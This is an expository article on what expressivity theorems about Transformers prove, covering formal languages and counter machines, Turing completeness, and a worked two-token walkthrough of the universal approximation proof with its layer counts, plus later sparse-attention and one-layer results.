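# Universal approximation, Turing completeness and counter languages: what the expressivity theorems about Transformers show and leave out

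## Background: what an expressivity theorem states, and about which Transformer

A Transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols, such as the words of a sentence, and computes an answer or a next symbol from it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture, and nearly every large language model in use today is a Transformer. A network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Expressivity is the set of functions a network can compute, or languages it can recognize, with some setting of those weights. An expressivity theorem describes part of that set, or a limit on it, without addressing how to find the weights.

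Expressivity theorems about Transformers have multiplied since 2019, and some seem to contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions about the network and about what counts as success. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that Transformers cannot recognise parity, the language of strings with an even number of 1s. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a Transformer that recognises it. Both results hold under their own assumptions. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) tabulates about twenty such results with their assumptions.

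### Inside the network

The input is a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words in a language model but usually single characters in the theorems. The input layer replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is the width of the network. It then adds a second vector, the positional encoding, which depends only on the token's place in the string. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of blocks, or layers, and each block changes every vector in two steps.

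Attention comes first, and it is the only step that moves information from one position to another. From the vector $x_i$ at position *i*, the block computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each by multiplying $x_i$ with a matrix of weights. It then forms

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}},\qquad z_i=W_O\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

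The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at position *i* matches the key at position *j*, and $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The middle formula, the softmax function, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output $z_i$ is a weighted average of the values, multiplied by one more matrix. A block usually runs several of these attention heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and adds their outputs.

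The block adds $z_i$ to $x_i$ instead of overwriting it. This residual connection keeps the earlier contents of the vector available to later blocks. A feed-forward layer then computes $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$ at each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second residual connection adds the result to the layer's input. Real networks also rescale the vectors in every block (layer normalisation). Many proofs leave this out, although Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, warn that how one models it can change the expressivity drastically.

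As an example of attention, take the third position of the string *aab* and let every vector have one entry. The value of *a* is +1, the value of *b* is −1, and the output matrix is 1. If all keys are zero, all three scores are zero and each token gets weight 1/3. The output is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3, which is the number of *a*'s minus the number of *b*'s, divided by the number of tokens. Attention therefore returns a proportion rather than a count, but a feed-forward layer can still test its sign to tell which letter is more common. If instead the query is 1 and the keys are 0, 0 and 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), the exponentials of the scores are 1, 1 and 2, the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the output is zero.

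Models that generate text add causal masking, which sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity for every later position *j* > *i*. This makes the corresponding weights exactly zero, so each vector depends only on its own token and earlier ones. To produce text, the network uses the last vector to score every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the string and runs again on the longer string. Researchers call a masked Transformer a decoder and an unmasked one an encoder. Either can also accept or reject a string. An output layer converts one of the final vectors, usually the last, into a number between 0 and 1, and the network accepts the string if that number is at least 1/2.

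### Languages and the machines that recognise them

Yes-or-no verdicts allow a comparison with the classical theory of computation. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of them, and a formal language is any set of strings. In *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) give two examples over the alphabet {a, b, c}, the four-element set {a, b, ab, ba} and the set of all strings of even length. A machine or network recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and no others. Strings may be arbitrarily long. Strobl and colleagues point out that a fixed maximum length would make every language finite, and many of the distinctions between kinds of machine would then disappear.

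The weakest machine here is the finite automaton. It has a fixed number of states, reads the string from left to right, and at each symbol moves to a state that depends only on the current state and the symbol. It accepts if it ends in one of its accepting states. Three states are enough to recognize the strings made by repeating *ab*, which are the empty string, *ab*, *abab*, *ababab* and so on. In one state the next symbol must be *a*, in another it must be *b*, and the third is a dead end for strings that have broken the pattern. Parity needs only two states.

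No finite automaton can recognize balanced brackets, because the number of open brackets can exceed any fixed number of states. A counter machine can store that number. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (Merrill, 2020) defines it as a finite automaton with a finite set of integer counters. At each symbol, the machine can add a constant to a counter, subtract a constant from it or reset it to zero, and its next move can depend on which counters are zero. One counter is enough for Dyck-1, the balanced strings over a single type of bracket. The machine adds one for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket. If a closing bracket arrives while the counter is at zero, it enters a dead-end state and rejects the string. Otherwise it accepts if the counter ends at zero. On (()) the counter runs 1, 2, 1, 0, so the machine accepts. On ())( the counter runs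 1, 0, and the machine rejects at the third bracket, even though the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.

*On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) studies Shuffle-Dyck at length. In this language, each of several bracket types must balance by itself but may cross the others, so a machine needs one counter per type to recognize it.

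The counter machines just described read their input once, taking exactly one step per symbol. The languages they recognise are called the counter languages. Merrill notes that these do not include the palindromes, the strings that read the same in both directions. Without the time limit, a machine needs only two counters to be as powerful as any computer.

The Turing machine gives "as powerful as any computer" a precise meaning. It has a finite set of states and an unbounded tape of cells. In each step the machine reads the current cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right or stays put, and changes state. It can recognise the strings of *a*'s whose length is prime, a language used in the experiments of *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025). One way is to cross off the string in groups of two, then three, and so on, and to reject if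 any group size smaller than the whole length fits exactly. A system is Turing-complete if it can recognise every language that some Turing machine recognises. A Turing machine may run forever on strings outside the language it recognises.

| Language | Contains | Does not contain | A machine that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating *a* and *b* | abab | abba | finite automaton |
| Parity (even number of 1s) | 0110 | 0111 | finite automaton |
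| Dyck-1 | (())() |)( | one counter, one pass |
| Shuffle-Dyck, two types | ([)] | ])[( | two counters, one pass |
| Prime-length strings | aaaaa | aaaa | Turing machine |

### The choices on which theorems differ

**Softmax or hard attention.** Softmax gives every visible token a positive weight. Hard attention, an idealisation common in proofs, divides all the weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens. Other names for it are average-hard and saturated attention. Some proofs instead use unique hard attention, which selects a single position even when several tie. In the *aab* example with scores 0, 0 and 0.693, hard attention returns −1, the value of the *b*. Multiplying the scores by ten brings softmax close to this result. The exponentials become 1, 1 and 1,024, the weights about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, and the output about −0.996. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete,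 Merrill and colleagues, 2026) defines hard attention as the limit of softmax as this multiplier grows.

However, the approximation depends on the length of the string. If the favoured token has 1,024 rivals instead of two, its weight drops from 0.998 to one half. A multiplier large enough for short strings fails on long ones, so Jiang and colleagues let it grow with the logarithm of the length.

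**Precision.** Computers store numbers with a limited number of bits. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) uses the usual definition of fixed precision, in which all weights and intermediate results lie in one finite set of numbers and the network rounds the result of every operation back into that set. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Fixed precision is the realistic case, since networks in use round their internal values to 16 or even 8 bits (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026, *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*).

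Fixed precision causes problems in proofs about strings of every length. Suppose a format has eight bits after the binary point, so its smallest positive number is 1/256. Equal weights of 1/600 over 600 tokens then round to zero, and the average comes out as zero. Many theorems therefore let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the length *n*, to about 10 bits for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million. This is roughly enough to give each position a distinct label. Other proofs assume unlimited precision, so a single number can hold an entire string in its digits. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that researchers widely regard this assumption as unrealistic.

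**Positional encoding.** A Transformer with neither a positional encoding nor a causal mask is insensitive to order, so it cannot distinguish *ab* from *ba*. A causal mask alone supplies some information about order, because each position can then attend to a different number of tokens. The original Transformer added sines and cosines of the position *i*. Proofs have also used *i* itself, 1/*i*, the binary digits of *i*, and *i*/*n*, which requires the length *n* to be known before the first token is processed. Relative encodings instead add to the attention score a term that depends on the pair of positions.

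A positional encoding can also do part of the computation, so when a proof uses an unusual one, it is worth checking how much the result depends on it. For example, one of the positional inputs to Chiang and Cholak's Transformer for parity is $(-1)^i$, which alternates between −1 and +1 along the string.

**Chain of thought.** Without chain of thought, the network passes the string once through its blocks and answers. If the number of blocks is fixed, a longer input gets no more successive steps of computation than a short one. With chain of thought, the model generates intermediate tokens and reads them back before it answers, so each token adds a pass and also serves as written memory. Strobl and colleagues find that no other option adds as much power. Some theorems limit the length of the chain, for instance to a number of tokens proportional to *n*. Jiang and colleagues set no limit.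 Their model accepts a string when it generates a designated final token, and it may go on generating forever, as a Turing machine may run forever.

**A single model or a family of models.** Some theorems supply one set of weights for inputs of every length. Others build a new model, often a larger one, for each bound on the length. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) points out that a large enough model could store a table of answers for any one input size, whereas a model of fixed size that handles every input size has to capture the pattern.

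A family with no restrictions can recognise even languages that no algorithm decides. Svete and colleagues give the example of the strings of *N* ones for which the *N*-th Turing machine, in some fixed list, eventually halts. An unrestricted family recognises this language because each length has only one string, and the model for that length can have the right answer built in. Careful theorems about families therefore require that one simple algorithm construct all the models, a condition called uniformity.

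### Two kinds of claim

Write θ for a complete setting of the weights and $T_\theta$ for the network with those weights. A typical expressivity theorem about languages concerns a class $\mathcal{C}$, for example the counter languages or all the languages that Turing machines recognise, and has the form

$$\text{for every } L\in\mathcal{C}\ \text{there is a }\theta\ \text{such that for every string } w:\quad T_\theta \text{ accepts } w \iff w\in L .$$

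With the phrases in this order, one θ must work for strings of all lengths. For a family of models the statement becomes "for every *L* and every bound *n* there is a θ such that, for every *w* of length at most *n*, ...", which is weaker, since θ may change with *n*. Brösamle and Eckstein's result has this weaker form. For every Turing machine and every bound on its running time, there is a Transformer that simulates the machine within the bound, and the Transformer's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the bound.

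Theorems about functions require approximation instead of exact recognition. A class of networks is a universal approximator if, for every continuous function *f* on a bounded domain and every tolerance ε > 0, it contains a network whose output stays within ε of *f* everywhere on that domain. Negative theorems show that no choice of parameters θ lets the network recognize a particular language. Positive results are called "lower bounds" on expressivity, and negative results "upper bounds".

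A learnability claim must also specify a source of data and a training procedure. In its common statistical form, the claim is that, given *m* examples drawn from that source, the procedure finds, with probability at least 1 − δ, weights whose error on new examples is at most ε. Both *m* and the procedure's running time must be feasible. Altabaa and colleagues ask separately whether some Transformer solves a task at all sizes and whether training on finite data will find it.

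For tasks on strings of unbounded length, the interesting question about learnability is whether a Transformer generalises to inputs longer than any seen in training. Jiang and colleagues define this formally. For each length *i*, a learning procedure selects a Transformer that reproduces the correct chain of thought, up to a total length of *i* tokens, on every input that fits. The procedure prefers simpler and smaller networks. The language counts as learnable if, from some *i* onward, every selected Transformer recognises it exactly, at all lengths. This procedure is an idealisation, since in practice people train with gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on a sample.

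## Transformers approximate any continuous function on sequences of fixed length

Universal approximation theorems are older than the Transformer. A feed-forward network with one hidden layer of $N$ units computes a sum $G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j\,\sigma(y_j\cdot x+\theta_j)$, where σ is a fixed activation function and the other parameters are weights. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that such sums can come within any ε > 0 of any continuous function at every point of the unit cube, provided σ is continuous and tends to 0 at −∞ and to 1 at +∞. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, required only that σ be continuous, bounded and not constant, and concluded that the layered architecture makes the networks universal, whatever the choice of σ. Leshno and Schocken (1991), in *Multilayer Feedforward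 Networks with Non-Polynomial Activation Functions Can Approximate Any Function*, extended the result to every activation function that is not a polynomial, including unbounded ones such as ReLU. Polynomials fail because a sum of polynomials of degree *k* never has a higher degree, however many units are added. None of these theorems limits the number of units. Cybenko stressed that the proof shows only that an approximation exists, and suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

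These theorems do not carry over to Transformers directly. One could write a sequence of *n* tokens of width *d* as a single list of *dn* numbers and feed it to a network of Cybenko's kind. But a Transformer's feed-forward layer receives one token at a time and applies the same weights to each, and attention mixes tokens only through products of pairs. It was not obvious that such a restricted machine could compute an arbitrary function of the whole sequence. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved that it can, in *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?*

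### The two theorems

Yun and colleagues fix the length *n* (at least 2) and the width *d* at the start. The input is a matrix *X* with *d* rows and one column per token, and the output is a matrix of the same shape. They measure the distance between two functions *f* and *g* by

$$d_p(f,g)=\Big(\int \|f(X)-g(X)\|_p^p\,dX\Big)^{1/p},\qquad 1\le p<\infty ,$$

which averages the error over all inputs. Cybenko's theorem bounds the error at every single input, a stronger guarantee. With *p* = 1, an error of 1 on a region of volume 0.001 adds only 0.001 to the distance.

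Without a positional encoding or a causal mask, a Transformer can compute only permutation-equivariant functions, meaning that rearranging the input tokens rearranges the outputs in the same way. Subtracting the average from every number in a list is permutation-equivariant, but taking running totals is not, since [1, 2] gives [1, 3] and [2, 1] gives [2, 3] rather than [3, 1]. The restriction holds because an attention score depends only on the contents of two tokens, the weighted sum is the same in any order, and the feed-forward layer applies the same function to every token.

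Their Theorem 2 states that for every continuous, permutation-equivariant function *f* that is zero outside some bounded region, and every ε > 0, there is a Transformer *g* without positional encodings such that $d_p(f,g)\le\varepsilon$. Each block of *g* has a feed-forward layer with four hidden units and two attention heads of size 1, meaning that queries, keys and values are single numbers.

Theorem 3 drops the requirement that *f* be permutation-equivariant. For every continuous *f* on a closed and bounded domain, there is a Transformer *g* with blocks of the same size and a table *E* of trainable positional encodings such that $g(X+E)$ comes within ε of *f*(*X*) in the same averaged sense.

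The number of heads and hidden units stays fixed as *n*, *d* or the required accuracy increases. Only the number of blocks grows, and neither theorem limits it. The classical networks instead have one hidden layer of unlimited width.

### The proof, worked for two tokens

The proof replaces *f* with a function that is constant on small cubes and builds a Transformer that works like a lookup table with one entry per cube. In the smallest interesting case, with two tokens of width one (*n* = 2, *d* = 1), an input is a point in the unit square. Cubes of width δ = 1/4 divide this square into sixteen small squares.

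A continuous function on a closed, bounded domain changes little over a short enough distance. Yun and colleagues therefore divide the domain into cubes of side δ, with δ small enough that *f* varies by less than ε/3 within each cube. They then replace *f* throughout each cube by its value at the centre.

**Rounding.** Feed-forward layers then move each input to the lower corner of its cube. Each layer handles one interval. The layer for the interval from 0.25 to 0.5 subtracts 0.05 from 0.3 and leaves numbers outside the interval unchanged. The input [0.1, 0.3] becomes [0, 0.25]. An extra layer sends any number outside the range from 0 to 1 to a large negative value, −16 in this example. Residual connections let the proof stack many feed-forward layers in a row, because an attention layer with zero output weights then leaves the vectors unchanged.

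**Identifying the sequence.** After rounding, the second token holds 0.25 whether the first token is 0, 0.5 or 0.75, but *f* may require a different output in each case. Yun and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentences "I am happy" and "I am Bob", where the word "I" must end up with two different values. Their solution, which they call a contextual mapping, assigns a number to every token of every sequence so that no number repeats within a sequence or appears in two different sequences. *Sampled Transformer for Point Sets* (Li, Walder and colleagues, 2023) calls these numbers "id-values". Averaging the tokens would not produce them, since [0, 0.75] and [0.25, 0.5] have the same average.

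The attention layers build the mapping from an operation that Yun and colleagues call the selective shift. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the current numbers and let *b* be a threshold. In one head, the key and the value of token *k* both equal $z_k$, and the query of token *j* is $z_j-b$, so the score is $(z_j-b)z_k$. This score increases with $z_k$ if $z_j$ is above *b* and decreases if $z_j$ is below *b*. Under hard attention, the head therefore returns the maximum of the sequence to tokens above *b* and the minimum to tokens below. The block's other head does the same with a higher threshold *b*′, and the output matrices subtract its result. The difference is the maximum minus the minimum for a token between *b* and *b*′, and zero for every other token. This is why the theorems use two heads.

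The construction uses one such layer for each grid value, in increasing order, with thresholds δ/2 below and above that value. Each layer multiplies the difference by 1/δ, here 4, and adds the result to the token. The layers act as follows on [0, 0.25].

1. The layer for 0 affects only the first token. The maximum minus the minimum is 0.25, and four times that is 1, so the sequence becomes [1, 0.25].
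2. The layer for 0.25 affects only the second token. The maximum is now 1 and the minimum 0.25, and four times the difference is 3, so the sequence becomes [1, 3.25].
3. The layers for 0.5 and 0.75 find no token between their thresholds and change nothing.

In general, a pair $l_1<l_2$ becomes $[\,l_1+4(l_2-l_1),\; l_2+12(l_2-l_1)\,]$. The grid values form six such pairs, and after this change their maxima are all different.

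| Rounded input | After the selective shifts | After the last shift |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.25] | [1, 3.25] | [209, 211.25] |
| [0.25, 0.5] | [1.25, 3.5] | [225.25, 227.5] |
| [0.5, 0.75] | [1.5, 3.75] | [241.5, 243.75] |
| [0, 0.5] | [2, 6.5] | [418, 422.5] |
| [0.25, 0.75] | [2.25, 6.75] | [434.25, 438.75] |
| [0, 0.75] | [3, 9.75] | [627, 633.75] |

The maxima cannot be equal, because the gap between the tokens contributes a multiple of 3 while the larger token contributes 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. For example, a maximum of 6.75 can only come from a gap of 0.5 and a larger token of 0.75. In longer sequences, each additional token contributes a term on a coarser scale, like another digit in a number. Yun and colleagues use this to show that the maximum determines the sequence up to the order of its tokens.

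One more attention layer, with a single head and the threshold 0, adds a large multiple of the maximum to every positive entry. In the example the factor is $\delta^{-3}=64$, so the entries 1 and 3.25 become 64 × 3.25 + 1 = 209 and 64 × 3.25 + 3.25 = 211.25. With two tokens the twelve numbers already differ before this layer, but with three tokens some may coincide. For example, the first token becomes 3 in both [0, 0.25, 0.75] and [0, 0.5, 0.75], because its shift depends only on the smallest and largest entries. The maxima of these two sequences before this layer are 42.75 and 39.75, so the layer adds different amounts to their tokens.

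For wider tokens, the construction first combines the *d* rounded entries of a token into a single number, with each entry as a digit. This number can take $(1/\delta)^d$ values, so the construction needs $(1/\delta)^d$ selective shifts and one final layer.

**Looking up the output.** Each token's number now identifies the whole sequence, so feed-forward layers can produce the output one token at a time. Suppose that in this part of the square *f* subtracts the average of the two entries from each. The centre of the small square is [0.125, 0.375], where *f* equals [−0.125, 0.125]. One layer therefore replaces 209 by −0.125, another replaces 211.25 by 0.125, and ten more replace the remaining numbers in the table. The correct output for the input [0.1, 0.3] is [−0.1, 0.1], so the error is 0.025 in each entry. The input [0.3, 0.1] produces the same numbers in the opposite order, as permutation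 equivariance requires.

The proof so far has used hard attention and activation functions with jumps, which must now be replaced with softmax and ReLU. Because *n* is fixed, scaling up the attention scores makes softmax as close to hard attention as needed. Four ReLU units can match any of the required activation functions except on two narrow intervals, where ramps replace the jumps. This is why the theorems use four hidden units.

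The ramps are one reason why the theorems bound only the average error. An input that falls on a ramp is badly rounded and may get an output far from *f*. Making the ramps narrower reduces the volume of such inputs but not the size of the error. The other reason is that two tokens can fall into the same cube. The selective shift then moves them together, and the construction for Theorem 2 outputs zero for such sequences. In the example this happens on four of the sixteen squares. The share of such sequences shrinks in proportion to $\delta^d$, so their contribution to the average error vanishes as the grid gets finer.

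### How positional encodings handle order and repetition

Words often repeat in text, so a rule that fails on repeated tokens would be a serious defect. Yun and colleagues avoid this problem in the construction for Theorem 3 by choosing a positional encoding that adds 0 to every entry of the first token, 1 to every entry of the second, 2 to the third and so on. If the original entries lie between 0 and 1, those of token *j* now lie between *j* − 1 and *j*, so two tokens can no longer share a cube.

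In the example, [0.1, 0.1] becomes [0.1, 1.1], which rounds to [0, 1], and the selective shifts turn it into [4, 13]. Inputs that differ only in order now also give different results. [0.1, 0.3] rounds to [0, 1.25] and ends with a maximum of 16.25, while [0.3, 0.1] rounds to [0.25, 1] and ends with a maximum of 10. The encodings are trainable in the theorem, but this table is the same for every target function. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework on the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures*, describe the same remedy more generally. Whenever a class of networks can approximate all functions with some permutation symmetry, a fixed positional encoding that separates the ranges of the tokens removes the symmetry.

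A bound on the averaged error $d_p$ does not by itself limit the error on text, because a language model receives one of finitely many embedding vectors at each position, and finitely many points have no volume. But the construction is accurate throughout every cube except close to the faces, so it is also accurate on text if one places the cubes so that the embeddings lie well inside them.

### The number of layers

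With positional encodings, the construction needs $dn/\delta$ rounding layers, $n(1/\delta)^d+1$ attention layers and on the order of $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$ lookup layers. Take eight tokens of width 16 and δ = 0.1. Rounding takes 1,280 layers and the contextual mapping about 8 × 10¹⁶. The lookup takes

$$n\,(1/\delta)^{dn}=8\times 10^{128}\approx 10^{129}$$

layers, since it needs an entry for each token of each rounded sequence. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Yun and colleagues ran their own experiments with BERT-base, a 12-block Transformer of width 768 that they trained on sequences of up to 512 tokens. For that width and length the formula gives a number with more than 393,000 digits.

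Without positional encodings, the count falls by a factor of *n*!, which is 40,320 for eight tokens, because one entry serves all orderings of the same tokens. Yun and colleagues compare this with an earlier theorem about residual networks without attention. Its construction would treat the sequence as a single vector of *dn* numbers and need on the order of $dn(1/\delta)^{dn}$ parameters. The Transformer needs that number divided by *n*! for permutation-equivariant functions, and the same number for other functions.

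The paper argues that no construction can avoid the exponential in the worst case. Continuity guarantees that *f* changes little within a small enough cube, but it doesn't constrain how the values in one cube relate to those in another, so *f* may have a bump of arbitrary height in every cube. To approximate all such functions, a network must in effect store *dn* output numbers for each of the $(1/\delta)^{dn}$ cubes. Each block has a number of parameters proportional to *d*, and the construction uses as many parameters, up to a constant factor, as there are numbers to store.

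This argument assumes that each parameter stores about one number. With unlimited precision, a single weight could hold many values in its digits, but the total number of bits needed still grows exponentially. Suppose the bump in each of *N* cubes points either up or down. That gives $2^N$ functions, and no single setting of the weights can approximate two of them well at every point. A network with *P* weights of *b* bits each has at most $2^{Pb}$ settings, so *Pb* must be at least *N* to approximate all the functions. In the example with eight tokens, that is 10¹²⁸ bits.

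The required network size thus comes from the function class rather than from Transformers, and functions with more structure than continuity can need much smaller networks. The network that subtracts an average does not need a table. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) lists several later theorems that give explicit rates relating network size to accuracy. One of them, by Wang and colleagues (2024), concerns targets with long but sparse memory, where the output depends on only a few tokens, possibly distant ones.

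The construction also needs high numerical precision. For eight tokens of width 16 and δ = 0.1, the numbers that identify sequences in the proof of Theorem 2 reach about 10²⁸⁷, while the proof guarantees only that two of them differ by at least 0.1. Telling them apart takes about 288 significant digits, or more than 950 bits, whereas the usual 64-bit format has about 16 digits. Spreading the information over the 16 entries of a vector could reduce the precision needed for each number, but any scheme has to distinguish 10¹²⁸ sequences.

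### What the theorems leave out

The number of layers, the table of positional encodings and the multipliers inside the attention layers all depend on the sequence length *n*. The theorems therefore give a separate model for each length, and they don't show how the network for eight tokens behaves on nine. They also cover only encoders.

Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026), in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, note that most universality theorems still fix the length before choosing the network, and they prove one that does not. A single causally masked Transformer, which receives the relative position *i*/*n* along with each token, stays within ε of the target at every position, on every admissible input and at every length. The theorem requires a strong condition on the inputs. In its simplest form, tokens *i* and *j* may differ by at most a constant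 times |*i* − *j*|/*n*, so neighbouring tokens must become more alike as the sequence gets longer. This suits a physical signal sampled more and more often over the same period. They exclude "unrestricted growth of a symbolic string" from their setting, and in their experiments the input embeddings of text did not show the regularity they found in physical time series.

For Transformers without a mask, *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners* (2024) proves a similar theorem in which the network does not depend on *n*. The theorem requires the target to be a continuous function of the proportions in which the different tokens occur. Parity is not such a function, because changing one symbol to 1 in a long string of zeros barely affects the proportions but reverses the answer.

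Yun and colleagues remark that universal approximation and Turing completeness do not imply each other. Turing completeness, the ability to simulate any Turing machine, concerns exact answers on discrete strings of every length, while their theorems concern approximate answers on continuous inputs of one fixed length. Having a separate approximating network for each length does not provide a single network that recognises a language over all strings. Conversely, a system that manipulates symbols perfectly may not accept real numbers as input, let alone approximate a continuous function of them.

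Yun and colleagues leave out layer normalisation to simplify the analysis. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Two vectors that differ only by a positive factor come out almost the same, which causes difficulty for constructions that store information in the size of a number. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of techniques for constructing Transformers by hand, layer normalisation complicates some expressivity proofs and is essential to others.

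Some constructions still work with normalisation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses internal vectors whose entries are only 0, 1 and −1, and replaces each entry with four numbers, two of them +1 and two −1. The resulting vector already has mean zero and standard deviation one, so normalisation leaves it unchanged. This method does not transfer directly to numerical identifiers that range over hundreds of orders of magnitude.

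A real Transformer has a fixed number of layers, whatever the function and the error tolerance. Sun and Yang (2020), in *An EM Approach to Non-autoregressive Conditional Sequence Generation*, derived a corollary of Theorem 2 for translation models that produce all output tokens at once. They noted that the theory allows as many layers as necessary, while models used in practice had around six.

They then trained a network with three encoder and three decoder layers on two artificial translation tasks. In the first, the network had to replace each digit *k* with *k* copies of itself, and it got 95.7% of 1,000 test sentences entirely right. The second task was the same except that four zeros appeared at random before or after each target sentence, and the network got none right. They had made sure that no source sentence had two different targets, so some function fitted the training data,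 and their corollary applied equally to both tasks. The theorems also don't address whether a trained network generalises to new sentences.

### Whether contextual mappings matter outside the proof

Since the feed-forward layers do the rounding and the lookup, attention is needed in the construction only to distinguish sequences. Cheng and colleagues generalise this to a condition called token distinguishability. Roughly, for any finite collection of sequences without repeated tokens, some stack of attention layers must make all their tokens different, except where the architecture's symmetry rules this out. Given flexible enough feed-forward layers, this suffices for universal approximation in the same averaged sense, again for a fixed length and without layer normalisation. They also show why some such condition is necessary. If every possible stack of attention layers maps a region of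 inputs to the same value at some token, no feed-forward layer can recover the differences, so the output at that token is constant on the region.

Their proof needs no explicit selective shifts, and one or a few attention layers can replace the $(1/\delta)^d$ layers of the original construction. The remaining layers are feed-forward.

Yun and colleagues tested the role of contextual mappings by replacing the attention in BERT-base with simpler operations that cannot compute them. They measured accuracy on MNLI, a benchmark in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Ordinary attention reached 78.2%, convolutions 73%, a fixed linear mixing of positions 72.3% and plain averaging 66%. The ranking fits the theory, but the modified models also had fewer parameters, 88 to 103 million against 110 million. When they replaced only the attention layers nearest the input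 with convolutions, replacing one or two of the twelve improved the results and replacing more made them worse. They doubted that a Transformer of fixed depth computes exact contextual mappings at all. They pointed to evidence that trained models give a word different vectors in different contexts but also group those vectors by meaning, which is not necessary for keeping sequences apart.

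## Universal approximation with one attention layer, with softmax and with sparse attention

The 2019 proof lets every token attend to every other, stacks far more attention layers than any real network has, and uses softmax only to imitate hard attention. Later theorems remove these features one by one. Approximating arbitrary continuous functions still takes exponentially large networks, with one exponentially wide layer in some constructions and exponentially many heads in others.

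### Sparse attention

Full attention computes *n*² scores per layer for *n* tokens, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. In sparse attention, each token attends to only a few others. Yun, Chang and colleagues proved in *$O(n)$ Connections are Expressive Enough* (2020) that networks with sparse attention can still approximate every continuous function on sequences of a fixed length, again in the averaged sense and with two heads and four hidden units per block.

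The pattern of connections must meet three conditions. Every token attends to itself. Some ordering of the tokens forms a chain in which each token attends directly to the one before it. Within some number *s* of layers, information from every token can reach every other token. This last condition is necessary because a token's output cannot depend on a token whose information never reaches it.

The star pattern meets all three conditions. One relay token attends to everything, and each other token attends to itself, its two nearest neighbours and the relay. For 512 tokens this gives 2,556 connections per layer, compared with 262,144 with full attention, and any token can reach any other in two layers through the relay.

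The selective shift in the 2019 proof needs the maximum and minimum of the whole sequence, which a token cannot compute from a few neighbours. Yun and colleagues therefore choose positional encodings that follow the chain, so that the shifts run through the tokens in order, and then use *s* layers instead of one to spread the final maximum. If the layers alternate between *k* patterns, the attention part takes $k(n-1)/\delta^d+s$ layers, roughly *k* times as many as before. The lookup part still takes as many layers as in 2019, which is 8 × 10¹²⁸ for eight tokens of width 16 and δ = 0.1. Sparsity reduces the computation per layer, but the network is still unrealistic.

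Cheng and colleagues later showed that the chain is unnecessary. It is enough that every token can reach every other, and the patterns may change irregularly from layer to layer. The number of attention layers then equals the number needed for information to get from every token to every other, which is two for the star.

### One attention layer

Kajitsuka and Sato (2023) show in *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?* that one layer of full attention with a single head is enough to approximate any continuous permutation-equivariant function on a bounded domain, given one feed-forward network before it and one after. The layer's query, key and value matrices have rank 1, so each extracts only one number from a token.

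They also proved that one layer of hard attention cannot separate sequences in this way, however many heads it has. Compare the sequences [1, 2, 5, 6] and [1, 3, 4, 6], with tokens of width one. The scores are multiples of the token values, so under hard attention the token 1 can get back only the largest value, the smallest, or the mean if all scores tie. These are 6, 1 and 3.5 for both sequences. Softmax gives every token some weight. If queries, keys and values all equal the token itself, the token 1 receives

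$$\frac{1e^1+2e^2+5e^5+6e^6}{e^1+e^2+e^5+e^6}\approx 5.659$$

in the first sequence and about 5.619 in the second. With scores ten times larger the difference shrinks to about 0.00005. The closer softmax comes to hard attention, the less of this information survives.

The Boltzmann operator maps a list of scores to their softmax-weighted average. Kajitsuka and Sato proved that it gives different results for different sets of scores if the scores within each set lie more than 2 ln *n* + 3 apart. That spacing forces the scores to be large, and the guaranteed difference between two results falls exponentially with the size of the scores. For sequences of eight tokens from a vocabulary of ten, with embeddings of width 16 that have length about 1 and lie at least 1 apart, their formula guarantees a separation of only about 10⁻⁵⁷²⁰⁰⁰. Actual separations may be much larger, as in the example, but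 the theorem does not guarantee this.

The second feed-forward network then looks up the output. It stores the lookup table in one wide layer, whereas the 2019 network spread it over many layers. For *N* sequences it needs about 2*dnN* weights, or 2.6 × 10¹³⁰ to handle every rounded sequence in the running example.

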